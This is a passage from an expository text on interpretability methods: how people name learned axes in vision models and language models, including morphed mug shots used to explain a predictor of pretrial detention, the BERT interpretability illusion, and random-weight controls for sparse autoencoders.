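A much larger study shows how often people find no pattern at all. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 image networks, 8,100 in total, to find out which dimensions recur across networks and what those dimensions have in common.

They skipped the odd-one-out choices and worked directly with similarities among 22,248 photographs, 12 from each of the 1,854 categories. If z_i is a network's activation for photograph i, taken from its next-to-last layer, the similarity of two photographs is

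S_ij = exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖² / 2σ²)

This is 1 when the activations are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. The method then fits a table of weights W, with one row per photograph and no negative entries, such that S ≈ WWᵀ, so the dot product of two photographs' weights approximates their similarity, as in SPoSE.

To measure how widely each dimension recurs, the researchers matched the dimensions of each pair of networks one to one. They computed the squared cosine between matched dimensions, corrected it for chance and averaged it over the other 161 networks. This average, the *universality* score, would be 1 for a dimension that every network shares exactly. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, so even the most widely shared dimensions differed considerably between networks.

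The researchers grouped similar dimensions and had people rate one from each group, for a total of 1,059 dimensions. They recruited 570 participants online and kept the 432 who passed an attention check. For each dimension, participants looked at a grid of the 64 highest-weighted images and judged whether these shared an object or concept, a visual property, both, or neither. The grid contained at most one image per category so that no single category could fill it, but this meant that a dimension specific to one or two categories would appear with dozens of unrelated images. Some narrow dimensions may therefore have looked meaningless to participants.

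| | Least universal dimensions | Most universal dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants found no shared property | 78% | 4% |

Participants judged 80% of the most universal dimensions to be semantic or a mix of semantic and visual. The share they judged purely visual was about the same at all levels of universality. The researchers repeated the experiment with 2,098 dimensions from three earlier depths in the networks, and people again found the more universal ones easier to interpret.

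The semantic majority appears only among the most universal dimensions. Across all the rated dimensions from the next-to-last layer, only 19% were semantic, which is compatible with the 2025 result that visual properties dominate in networks. A network can share its semantic dimensions with many others even if most of its dimensions are visual or mixed, or have no pattern people can see.

Participants agreed only moderately on their ratings. On average, a participant's answer matched the majority for that dimension 65% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choices among the four options. When the researchers split the participants into two groups of equal size, the groups reached the same majority answer in 57% of cases. Agreement was highest when the majority saw no shared property and lowest for mixed dimensions. For mixed dimensions, those who disagreed with the majority split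 almost evenly between "semantic" and "visual", so they had probably noticed one half of the mixture. For visual dimensions, those who disagreed most often answered that the images had nothing in common. People evidently differ in whether they notice a subtle texture or shape, as well as in what they call it.

Two other measures supported the ratings. A language model's numerical representations of the category names predicted the weights of dimensions that people had called semantic or mixed, but not those of visual ones. Simple image statistics, such as brightness and colour, did the reverse. For dimensions that people had called purely semantic or purely visual, comparing the two predictions usually gave the same answer as the participants, with a score of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing. Language models were a weaker substitute for people. Labels based on their descriptions of the same grids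 matched the human majority for 52% of dimensions.

The dimensions that people could not interpret were just as important for reproducing the networks' own similarities. Removing a dimension from the table W worsens its fit to those similarities, and the size of this loss was almost uncorrelated with the dimension's universality (0.01). Someone who studied only the dimensions with clear names would therefore miss much of how a network organizes images.

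### How much of the naming comes from the method?

Sparse, positive dimensions may be easy to name because of how the algorithm builds them. Few objects score high on each dimension, so the top images are likely to resemble one another. Because no weights are negative, one dimension cannot cancel part of another, and no dimension has an opposite end to explain. Zheng and colleagues required positive weights so that each one could be read as the degree to which an object has some property. If people can then name most of the dimensions, their success reflects this requirement as well as the objects themselves.

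The objection is stronger because SPoSE's predicted choices depend only on dot products, which stay the same if all the weight vectors are rotated together. For example, rotating the food and red dimensions from the earlier example by 45 degrees gives the new dimensions (food + red)/√2 and (red − food)/√2. The tomato's weights change from (1.5, 1.0) to (1.77, −0.35), and the fire engine's from (0, 1.2) to (0.85, 0.85). Their similarity is still 1.2, so every prediction stays the same, but "redness minus foodness" is a much harder dimension to name. The judgments alone can't be used to choose between the two sets of dimensions. That choice depends on SPoSE's rules against negative weights and in favour of sparse ones.

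The SPoSE dimensions predict judgments they were not fitted to. Zheng and colleagues tested the model on 614 new triplets, each judged by at least 20 people, and it predicted 63.7% of the answers. Guessing would give 33.3%, and because people disagree, even a perfect model could reach only about 67.3%. SPoSE achieved nearly nine tenths of the possible improvement over guessing. In a harder test with 48 objects from different categories, its predicted similarities correlated at 0.90 with people's. These results are strong evidence that 49 dimensions are enough to describe most of what people do in the task, but they don't show that the named dimensions are the right ones, because a rotated version would score exactly the same.

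Reproducibility is more relevant here because it concerns the individual dimensions. Zheng and colleagues ran SPoSE 11 more times from different random starting points. On average, they matched about 39 dimensions between any two runs with a correlation of at least 0.8. The data and the rules together therefore determine most of the dimensions, but roughly ten of the 49 depend noticeably on the starting point, so any names for those deserve less trust. VICE was designed partly to improve on this. A later application of VICE, *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials*, reports that the dimensions kept their meaning in the five best models, which had between five and nine dimensions. However, the correlation it gives, 0.92, compares the models' similarities between materials, which rotation also leaves unchanged.

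Zheng and colleagues also compared the dimensions with properties, such as "made of metal" or "is red", that other people had listed for the same objects in an earlier study. These people had not seen the dimensions or their top images. For the typical dimension, weights predicted from the listed properties correlated at 0.58 with the actual weights of objects left out of the fitting. This test does depend on which dimensions the algorithm chose. It suggests that many of them correspond to properties people would mention anyway, though much of the variation in the weights remains unexplained.

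The 2026 study offers the most direct evidence that banning negative weights does not guarantee interpretable dimensions. All 8,100 dimensions came from the same procedure, which included this ban, yet people found nothing in common among the top images for 78% of the least universal ones. A supplement to the 2025 study likewise warns that sparse, non-negative dimensions are not always interpretable. The procedure also does not produce shared dimensions from every input. Mahner, Lam and colleagues applied it to random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks, and compared the resulting dimensions with those of trained networks. Their universality scores averaged 0.03 to 0.05, while the trained networks' own dimensions averaged 0.20.

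The method does not guarantee that people can name a dimension, but it may make this more likely. To measure this effect, researchers could rotate a set of dimensions at random and show the same raters the top images for each dimension before and after the rotation. The rotated dimensions would describe the same similarities, so any drop in the share of dimensions that people could name would come from the choice of axes.

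## A predictor of judges' decisions named from morphed faces

A network can also learn an axis by predicting how people behave. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a network to predict from a defendant's mug shot whether a judge would jail that person before trial. To learn which facial features raised or lowered the prediction, they generated pairs of synthetic faces that looked alike but had very different predictions, and asked people to name the difference. They used these pairs instead of photos of the defendants at the two extremes.

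### Predicting detention from a photograph

In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan used records of 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges jailed about 23% of defendants. They trained the network on 22,696 cases and tested it on 9,604 others. They did not use another 19,009 cases until a journal had accepted their article, then repeated the main analyses on them and got similar results.

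The network predicts the probability that a judge will detain the person in each photograph. These probabilities rank faces as a projection score does, because a standard image classifier computes its output from a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer. The researchers stress that they do not claim a face shows who will commit a crime.

They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen detained defendant has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen released one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.625 from the photograph alone, and a model that also used the charge, prior record, age and gender reached 0.780. The photograph therefore accounts for a large part of what the full model can predict:

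(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 44.6%

Measured instead by the share of variation explained (R²), it accounts for about 27%. Actual detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions and the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

Some of what the network had learned was already known. For example, its predictions were about 12 points higher for men than for women. But known features explained only 22.3% of the variation in the predictions. These included gender, age, race, skin tone, ratings of how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy each face looked, and people's guesses about what the judge would do.

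### Why saliency maps did not help

A *saliency map* highlights the pixels that matter most to a network's output. If m(x) is the prediction for an image x, the map shows where the gradient ∇m(x) is large.

Ludwig and Mullainathan tried this on a network that predicted a defendant's age, an attribute everyone can recognize. The map highlighted almost the entire face, because age affects skin, hair and face shape.

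Even a more selective map would not show what the image would look like at either end of an axis, which people need to know to name the axis. For example, a map for a network that tells cats from dogs might highlight the whiskers. This would show that the network is sensitive to the whiskers, but not whether longer or shorter ones would move its output toward "cat".

The researchers also considered *eigenfaces*, the principal components of the pixels in a set of face photographs. The first nine explained 62% of the variation among the mug shots but offered little insight into detention. Eigenfaces are combined pixel by pixel, and a blend of two faces made this way does not look like a real face.

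### Moving a face along the gradient

Changing the pixels along the gradient, as in activation maximization, raises the prediction. But very few combinations of pixels are faces, so after many steps the image no longer looks like a face.

To keep the images realistic, the researchers first trained a *generative adversarial network* on mug shots. In this network, a generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and a second network is trained to distinguish the generator's images from real photographs. The two train against each other, and as both improve, the generator's images look more like real mug shots. In the working paper of the same title, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2023) describe a generator trained on 33,100 photographs, with 512 numbers in z.

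They could then change z instead of the pixels:

z ← z + α ∇_z m(G(z))

Here α is the step size, and the gradient is with respect to z. Every new z produces another realistic face. The researchers started from one random face and repeated the step until the prediction was high. They then returned to the original face and subtracted the gradient until the prediction was low. They call this *morphing*. In one example, the two faces had predictions of 13% and 41%, roughly half and nearly twice the average detention rate.

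Showing real people from the two extremes would have been simpler, but real faces differ in many ways unrelated to detention. Suppose that faces vary in 100 independent yes-or-no traits, each present in half of all faces, and that judges react to only one of them. A detained and a released defendant would then differ in about 50 traits, nearly all of them irrelevant. More pairs would help, because the chance that an irrelevant trait differs in the same direction in all n pairs is only 2 × (1/4)ⁿ. With three pairs, about three of the 99 irrelevant traits would do so, and with five, usually none. But real faces have far more traits, and many occur together. If a beard often accompanies the trait that matters, more pairs will not separate the two, just as more photographs of birds on branches would not separate the birds from the branches.

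Morphing addresses this second problem because it is an experiment on the network. The differences between the two synthetic faces must together have caused the change in prediction, whereas a trait common among real high-scoring faces might not affect the prediction. But if a morph changes both the beard and the jaw, the pair of faces doesn't show how much each change contributed. One of the changes may even have no effect and appear only because the generator learned that it usually accompanies the other.

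### A test on age

Ludwig and Mullainathan first tested whether people could identify an axis from pairs of morphed faces when the researchers already knew what it represented. They morphed faces along the gradient of the age predictor and showed each participant 50 pairs from a set of 100. Participants knew only that one face in each pair had more of some hidden feature. They guessed which one, learned whether they were right, and earned five cents for each correct answer. Excluding the first ten pairs, which were treated as practice, participants chose the older face 97.8% of the time.

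Participants then described the difference in their own words. Three research assistants with no other role in the project sorted the descriptions into categories, and 81.5% fell under age or hair colour. Counting hair colour as a success is reasonable because hair turns grey with age, but someone who labelled the axis "grey hair" would misjudge an elderly man with dyed hair.

The test shows that morphs can convey a familiar attribute that a network predicts very well. A detention predictor probably combines many weaker influences, so morphs were far from guaranteed to work as well for it.

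### From "scruffy" to "well-groomed"

In the main experiment, 54 people each saw 50 pairs of faces morphed along the detention gradient and chose the face they thought would be detained. They again received feedback and were paid for correct answers. At first they did little better than chance. Their accuracy rose by more than 10 percentage points after 20 pairs and reached 67% after 30.

Another group, shown pairs of real mug shots, picked out the detained defendant only 51.4% of the time, even with practice. The tasks were too different for this lower accuracy to show that morphs are easier to learn from. With real photographs, the correct answer was the judge's actual decision, which depends on much besides the face. The network's AUC was 0.625, so someone who imitated it perfectly would be right for only 62.5% of random pairs, and probably fewer of these pairs, which the researchers had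 matched on gender, race and age. With morphs, the correct answer was the network's own ranking, which a perfect imitator would get right every time.

The real photographs also did not come from the predictor's extremes, so the experiment does not show whether morphs work better than extreme examples. In *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, a lecture for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) note that researchers have rarely compared such choices systematically.

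After the 50 pairs, participants described the differences they had seen. Common words included "shaved", "cleaner", "shorter", "moustache" and "scruffy". Three assistants who did not know the study's findings devised categories for the comments, and a comment counted towards a category if at least two of them put it there. When one assistant put a comment in a category, another did the same 60% of the time, compared with about 5% for random sorting. Nearly 40% of participants mentioned how well-groomed the defendant looked (a footnote gives 35%).

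Ludwig and Mullainathan left the naming to outsiders to avoid projecting their own ideas onto the morphs, as people do with inkblots. They also checked whether the names given depended on which of the 100 pairs each participant saw. When one participant named grooming, 31% of those who had seen mostly different pairs named it too, close to the 35% for the whole group.

Many participants independently mentioned grooming in their open-ended answers, although most did not. This is good evidence that the morphs showed something real, but weaker evidence for the exact label "well-groomed", because that category covers many comments and "clean-shaven" would fit several of the common words just as well.

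### Looking again with grooming held constant

One noticeable feature can distract people from others, so the researchers repeated the procedure with pairs that differed in predicted detention but not in grooming. In principle, they could have removed from each step the part that changes grooming. If g is the gradient of predicted detention and h is the gradient of predicted grooming, the remaining step is

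g′ = g − (g·h / h·h) h

For example, if g = (2, 1) and h = (1, −1), then g′ = (1.5, 1.5). This vector is at right angles to h, so a small step along it changes predicted detention but not predicted grooming.

But predicted grooming can differ from actual grooming. The network's predictions were off by an average of 0.63 points on a nine-point scale, and a single morph takes hundreds of steps. The errors would tend to push the face in the same direction rather than cancel out, because every step moves towards higher or lower predicted detention, which is itself related to grooming.

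Instead, the researchers trained a new detention predictor on matched pairs of photographs. Each pair showed a detained defendant and a released one with the same grooming score and a similar skin tone. They matched on skin tone because it was related to the grooming ratings. Grooming does not help distinguish detained from released defendants in these data, so relying on it would not improve the new network's predictions. Some of the resulting morphs still differed slightly in grooming, and perhaps in age.

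Fifty-two people looked at the new pairs. This time they often used words such as "wider", "rounded", "big" and "jaw", and about 22% of the comments referred to a fuller or heavier face. The researchers called this feature "heavy-faced". Defendants with heavier faces had a lower predicted chance of detention, as did those who looked well-groomed.

The second feature explained more of the original predictor than the first. People probably named grooming first because it is easier to notice. The researchers point out that the order of discovery depends on how noticeable a feature is as well as how much it matters. The same approach would work with ordinary extreme examples. If someone had labelled the axis of praise and complaints "exclamation marks", they could select high- and low-scoring texts with the same punctuation, then look for what still separated them.

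### How much of the predictor the names explain

To test the names on real photographs, Ludwig and Mullainathan recruited 343 new people to rate mug shots on a nine-point scale for grooming, and did the same for heaviness of face. They then measured how much of the variation in the network's predictions each set of features explained across the 9,604 test cases.

| Features | Variation in predictions explained (adjusted R²) |
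|---|---|
| Well-groomed | 2.5% |
| Heavy-faced | 3.8% |
| Both new features | 6.0% |
| Gender | 19.5% |
| Both new features and gender | 25.8% |
| All previously known features | 22.3% |
| All known and new features | 27.3% |

Both names passed the test. Faces with higher ratings had lower predictions, and this relationship hardly changed when the researchers accounted for the known features. But each name describes only a small part of the predictor. Most of the 27% total comes from gender, and adding the two new features to the known ones raised the share by only five percentage points.

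Grooming explains one fortieth of the variation in the network's predictions. From the naming stage alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that the network mostly judges grooming, because participants learned to predict its choices, many of them named grooming, and new raters confirmed that grooming was related to the predictions.

A feature with such a small share can still be very noticeable in a morph. An R² of 0.025 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16, and the published regression figures imply that the predictions have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The faces at 13% and 41% are therefore about 2.5 standard deviations apart. If the relationship is linear, two real faces with the same gap in prediction would differ by an average of only 0.16 × 2.5 = 0.4 standard deviations in rated grooming, which would be hard to notice. A morph, however, starts from one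 face and must produce the whole gap through changes the generator can make to it, so it can show a larger difference in grooming than typically separates real people.

Noisy ratings also lower the measured share. Two people who rated the same face for grooming agreed so little that their scores correlated at only 0.14. The researchers averaged about 10.8 ratings for each test photograph, and a standard formula for the reliability of an average gives

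10.8 × 0.14 / (1 + 9.8 × 0.14) ≈ 0.64

If the raters' errors were independent, perfectly measured grooming would explain about 0.025 / 0.64 ≈ 3.9% of the predictor's variance, compared with the 2.5% measured from the noisy ratings. Grooming would therefore explain only a small part of the predictor even without the noise.

Some of the unexplained 73% of the variation in the predictions may be error that has nothing to do with judges, rather than the effect of undiscovered features. A second measure avoids this problem by using actual detention decisions. The named features together explain 2.2% of the variation in these decisions, and adding the network's prediction raises this to 3.9%. The network's prediction alone explains 3.3%, so the 1.7 points it adds are about half of its explanatory power. Dell and Rambachan interpret the 27% as showing that most of what the predictor picks up is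 still unnamed, but the unnamed share is closer to half when measured by what helps to predict real decisions.

The named features were also directly related to judges' decisions. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the most and least well-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the heaviest and least heavy faces. Facial heaviness still helped predict decisions after Ludwig and Mullainathan accounted for the network's prediction, so people's idea of a heavy face included information that the network had missed. A label can therefore help us understand judges' decisions even when it does not match the axis it came from.

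Both features seem to have been new to people who work with defendants. When 15 staff members of a public defender's office and a legal aid society were asked how judges decide, the only aspect of appearance they mentioned was race. After looking at real mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. A sample of 15 is weak evidence that practitioners in general are unaware of these features.

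### What the generator can and cannot change

People can name a feature from the morphs only if the generator can draw it. If the network relied on a particular kind of scar that the generator had failed to learn, no pair would reveal it. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that, for a version of the generator trained on men, about 78% of its images were close to some real mug shot, but only 57% of the real mug shots were close to any image it could produce. That compares well with other face generators of the time. The researchers also avoided unusual starting faces, so rare features were even less likely to appear.

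A generator can also introduce unrelated differences. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) used a newer image model, which edits photographs according to written instructions, to make people look innocent or criminal. A classifier could tell the two sets apart with about 97% accuracy, but the model had added mug-shot backgrounds, police placards and text to the "criminal" versions, which would explain the result even if the faces had not changed. The researchers had to forbid these additions. Anyone asked to name the difference between such pairs would have named the placards, and learned something about the image model instead of about faces. Ludwig and Mullainathan's generator was less exposed to this problem because it was trained only on mug shots with the same plain grey background.

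The network could respond to grooming or a heavy face even if neither influences judges. A well-groomed defendant might act more confidently in court, for example, and the judge might be reacting to that. Ludwig and Mullainathan partly addressed this with a laboratory experiment in which online participants played the judge. The participants saw synthetic faces morphed to look more or less well-groomed, or more or less heavy, together with randomly assigned charges and criminal records.

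Participants were more likely to detain defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. These effects were as large as those of raising a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest by 4 and 6 percentile points, respectively. The defendants existed only as pictures and written records, so their behaviour in court could not explain the result. But the morphs might also have changed other aspects of their appearance, and the participants made quick, hypothetical choices online and were not judges. The researchers say only a field experiment could settle the question.

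### Later work with heartbeats and written notes

Dell and Rambachan describe several cases in which researchers have since applied the same approach to other kinds of data. In 2026, Obermeyer and colleagues applied morphing to electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They trained a network to predict sudden cardiac death, generated pairs of recordings that differed in predicted risk, and had people describe the differences. This led them to a previously unknown warning sign.

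Text is harder to morph than faces, because a change along one direction in a language model often alters several properties of a text at once. Researchers can't get around this by asking a model to rewrite a text so that it scores higher along the direction, because the instruction would have to include the description they are trying to find.

Baron and colleagues (2026) therefore returned to real examples in their study of child-protection investigations in Michigan. They trained a model to predict from an investigator's notes whether the agency would open a case. To reduce irrelevant differences, they grouped cases whose administrative records indicated similar risk, then compared the notes that received the highest predictions in each group with those that received the lowest. A language model named five themes, such as confirmed injury and evidence of adequate care. This matching controls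 only for what the records contain, whereas a morph holds much more constant because it starts from a single face.

The five themes captured about 84% of the predictive signal in the notes. This figure isn't comparable to the 27% for judges, because it is a share of the improvement in AUC over guessing. On that measure, the named features in the detention study together reach an AUC of 0.601 against the network's 0.625, or 81% of its improvement over guessing, though some of that 81% comes from information the network missed. The same set of names can therefore look nearly complete or very partial, depending on whether the researcher measures how well it predicts the outcome or how well it reproduces the axis.

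Language models can also easily write a great many labels, some of which will fit by chance. In one project that Dell and Rambachan cite, only 13 of 3,296 candidate descriptions remained after a statistical correction for testing so many.

Their own reanalysis of a survey about inflation gives a rare estimate of how much is lost when researchers replace scores with names. They predicted respondents' inflation expectations from background information and 20 features of the respondents' written answers. With the features' numerical activations, the model explained 16.7% of the variation in new responses. When they replaced the activations with whether each answer matched the features' names, it explained 14.7%, compared with 10.8% for background information alone. The names therefore kept about two thirds of what the activations added, though this fraction is uncertain because the test set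 had only 589 responses.

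## BERT sentences and the patterns people find along random directions

In the experiments with photographs and faces, people named each axis from a single collection of images. They might have chosen different names if they had seen a different collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) tested this possibility in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using sentences from four text corpora.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, reads a whole sentence at once and computes an activation for it at every layer. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the final layer and called each position in its activation a neuron. When they ranked the sentences in one corpus by their activation on neuron 221, the top sentences suggested the label "song titles". The top sentences suggested historical events with dates in a second corpus and something else in a third. A researcher with only one of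 these corpora would have had no reason to doubt the label it suggested.

### A blind test with random directions

The four corpora held 624,712 sentences in total. Annotators looked at ten sentences at a time and wrote down any pattern they noticed. Some sets were the top ten sentences for one of 25 neurons or for one of 33 random directions, which combine all the neurons with arbitrary weights. Another 29 sets each contained ten sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were extreme or random.

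| Source of the ten sentences | Sets with an agreed pattern | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 20 of 25 | 80% | 61–91% |
| Top of a random direction | 27 of 33 | 82% | 66–91% |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 | 14% | 5–31% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues gave no confidence intervals. Those in the table come from Wilson's formula, a standard choice for small samples. For a rate p in n sets, with z = 1.96, the limits are

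[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The random directions were 2 percentage points ahead of the neurons, but a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from the neurons being 22 points behind to their being 19 points ahead. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the sets as independent when some of them shared sentences. The experiment was therefore too small to show that neurons and random directions are equally easy to label.

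A pattern in the top ten sentences is very weak evidence that an axis is special. Suppose someone thinks an axis is equally likely to be a BERT neuron or a random direction, then finds a pattern in its top sentences. Because people found patterns for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, the probability that the axis is a neuron falls from 50% to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.82), or about 49%. The rate for random directions is 68 percentage points higher than the rate for random sentences, a difference far too large to be sampling error.

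The test also provides little evidence about axes other than BERT's neurons, which may be unusually poor axes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) examined the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output, and found that its individual coordinates were also no easier to interpret than random directions.

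Across the four corpora, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. If they agreed on a pattern 80% of the time in every corpus, a neuron would have an average of 3.2 patterns, counting repeats, so 2.5 distinct ones would mean that a pattern from one corpus rarely appeared in another. The exact number depends on how strictly someone separates patterns, and it would be lower if "songs" and "music" counted as one.

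### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes for the patterns people find along random directions: annotators readily see patterns, corpora cover different kinds of sentence, and neighbouring sentences in BERT's space tend to resemble each other.

Annotators varied widely, reporting from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction. A study with a single annotator could therefore make the same directions look clear or obscure, depending on the annotator. But eagerness to find patterns explains only a small part of the main result, because the annotators were equally eager when they looked at random sentences, and they agreed on a pattern in only 14% of those sets. Although the top sentences of a random direction usually do have something in common, it is a mistake to conclude that the direction represents it.

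Labels fail to carry over between the four corpora because each corpus occupied a separate region of BERT's activation space and covered only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Suppose restaurant reviews differ mainly in the first number, which rises with praise, while weather reports differ mainly in the second, which rises with temperature. Someone who ranks the reviews along the axis v = (0.8, 0.6) from the earlier example will label it "praise", and someone who ranks the weather reports will label it "heat". Each label is correct for its own corpus but wouldn't work for the other.

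Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the third cause with a *locality score*, which measures how closely a direction's top sentences cluster in the activation space. Sentences that are close together in that space tend to have similar meanings, so a tight cluster usually looks like a pattern.

It is not obvious why the sentences that score highest on a random direction should form a cluster, because they would not if the activations formed an evenly round cloud. The smaller standard version of BERT has 768 numbers per activation. In a round cloud with a variance of 1 in each dimension, the squared distance between two random sentences averages 2 × 768 = 1,536. Two sentences from the top of one direction have nearly the same score on it but differ freely in the other 767 dimensions, so their squared distance still averages about 1,534. They would be almost as scattered as random sentences and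 would share only whatever that direction encoded.

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a random direction picks up part of this variation. Suppose one principal component holds a tenth of the total variance and the rest is spread evenly. Scores along a random direction then share, on average, about 9% of their variance with that component, a correlation of about 0.3. As in the earlier example with punctuation, this is enough to put about nine of the top ten sentences on the same side of the component's average.

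A few outlying sentences added to the problem by appearing in the top ten for many directions. A sentence's score is its distance from the centre multiplied by the cosine of its angle to the axis, so a distant sentence can score highly even at an ordinary angle. Among 156,000 sentences, a quarter of the total, an ordinary sentence would reach the top ten on about one random direction in 16,000. If the scores follow a bell curve, a sentence three times as far from the centre would do so on about one in ten. Two unrelated directions can therefore get the same label because the same outlying sentences top both rankings.

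### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguish three ways a direction can relate to a concept, any of which could produce the same ten top sentences. A *global* concept changes along the direction in the same way for any text. A *dataset-level* concept changes steadily along it, but only within one corpus. A *local* concept appears only in a small cluster of neighbouring sentences and is unrelated to the rest of the ranking.

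A neuron may still represent a global concept even if people label it differently in different corpora. If a corpus contains no song titles, even a perfect detector of song titles must rank something else at the top. To test whether neuron 221 responds to song titles in general, someone would have to add song titles to the other corpora and see where they rank.

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for global concepts with a test that uses the whole ranking. They divided the scores into five bands and counted how often each word occurred in each band. If the neuron or direction carries a global concept, words related to that concept should become steadily more common, or steadily rarer, from the lowest band to the highest. Five different frequencies can occur in 5! = 120 orders. Only one is a steady rise and only one a steady fall, so chance alone would produce a steady change for 2/120, or 1.7%,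 of words. They found steady changes more often than that, which is evidence that some directions carry global concepts.

A steady change can still be very small, and in a large vocabulary many words will show one by chance, about 17 in every 1,000. A second corpus would make the test much stricter. If the bands in the two corpora are independent, the probability that a word rises in both or falls in both by chance is 2 × (1/120)², or 1 in 7,200.

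A direction can pass this stricter test without having any special role in the network. Random directions can also show steady changes in word frequency, because they correlate with the main components of the activations. The five bands help separate global concepts from local ones, but comparing a learned direction with random directions still requires running the same test on both.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

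Random directions in BERT are still directions in a trained network, so the patterns along them could come from its training. Another control uses a network with random weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper runs a similar test on a BERT with random weights. It computes activations for 300 sentences from film reviews, finds the principal components at each layer and checks which of them correlate with whether a review is positive. Some components correlate at the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

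Luck can explain these correlations, because about 10 of every 200 unrelated components pass that threshold. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove them. According to the paper, a harder problem is that some results are much better than chance but no better than those the same method achieves on a random network. For example, a classifier trained on the random BERT's activations predicts sentiment with some success. It can do this because a random network still gives "wonderful" and "awful" different activations, and the classifier can learn which is which from the labelled reviews.

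Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested labels in this way in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the trained models with copies that had random weights. Some copies kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and others had random ones. As a further control, they fed the trained models noise, using a new random vector each time a token occurred, so even two uses of the same word had unrelated inputs.

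A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones on which the feature was active. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the scores for noise were close to chance. For the smallest models, trained networks more clearly outscored random ones.

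A short calculation suggests how a network that has learned nothing can have features with good labels. Suppose that a token's embedding is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero values and the columns of D are the directions for those values. A layer with random weights W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z

The list z is unchanged and only its directions are new, so a sparse autoencoder can still find the values in z. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but in simulations by Heap and colleagues, the sparse structure remained after these steps and sometimes became stronger.

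To see what kind of features these were, the researchers measured how widely each one spread its activity over different tokens. If p_t is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token t, the *entropy* is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A feature that responds only to the token "because" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones in trained networks but stayed low in random networks, so most features in the random networks responded to one or a few tokens.

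Labels for single-token features are easy to write and confirm. For example, "the word 'because'" may predict a feature's activity perfectly. Unlike the BERT labels, which fitted the top sentences in one corpus and failed in the next, such a label can be correct in every corpus. The mistake would be to treat the feature as something the network learned. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score for labels cannot show that sparse autoencoders find more than such features in trained networks. They do not claim that the autoencoders find nothing more.

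### Random axes inside a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made parts of the autoencoder random. Most of their tests used one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and autoencoders with 73,728 features. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random values. In a second, they could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In a third, the encoder's directions stayed random.

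For each version, the researchers chose 200 features at random. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each feature from up to 15 of the texts that activated it most. Another copy of the model read only the label and predicted which of 100 other texts would activate the feature. Half of those texts did. For one common type of autoencoder, these predictions were 90% accurate with full training and 88% accurate when the decoder had to stay near its random starting values. Labels for features from the restricted versions included "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

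The restricted version is much less random than it sounds, although it appears at first to repeat the BERT result for modern features. A label describes when a feature is active, which is determined by the encoder, and the encoder was trained. Shi and colleagues also point out that, in the decoder controls, the researchers still trained whatever they had not frozen.

A cosine of 0.8 also leaves the decoder a lot of room. A direction v at this limit can be written as

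v = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction and the direction of a given concept typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02 in size. After training, v can have a cosine of about 0.6 with the concept, thirty times as much.

The version with a random encoder is closer to the BERT study's control, because random directions determine which texts activate each feature. Its labels did much worse, with only about 30% of features scoring above 70% accuracy, while the fully trained autoencoder averaged 90%. In the BERT study, annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons. The two studies differ in many ways, but a likely reason for the different results is that GPT-4o-mini had to use the label to make predictions about new texts, whereas the BERT annotators only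 had to notice something in the ten sentences they were shown.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They also ran a simulation using artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some of which were active much more often than others. Three of four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequently active.

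### The case for better axes

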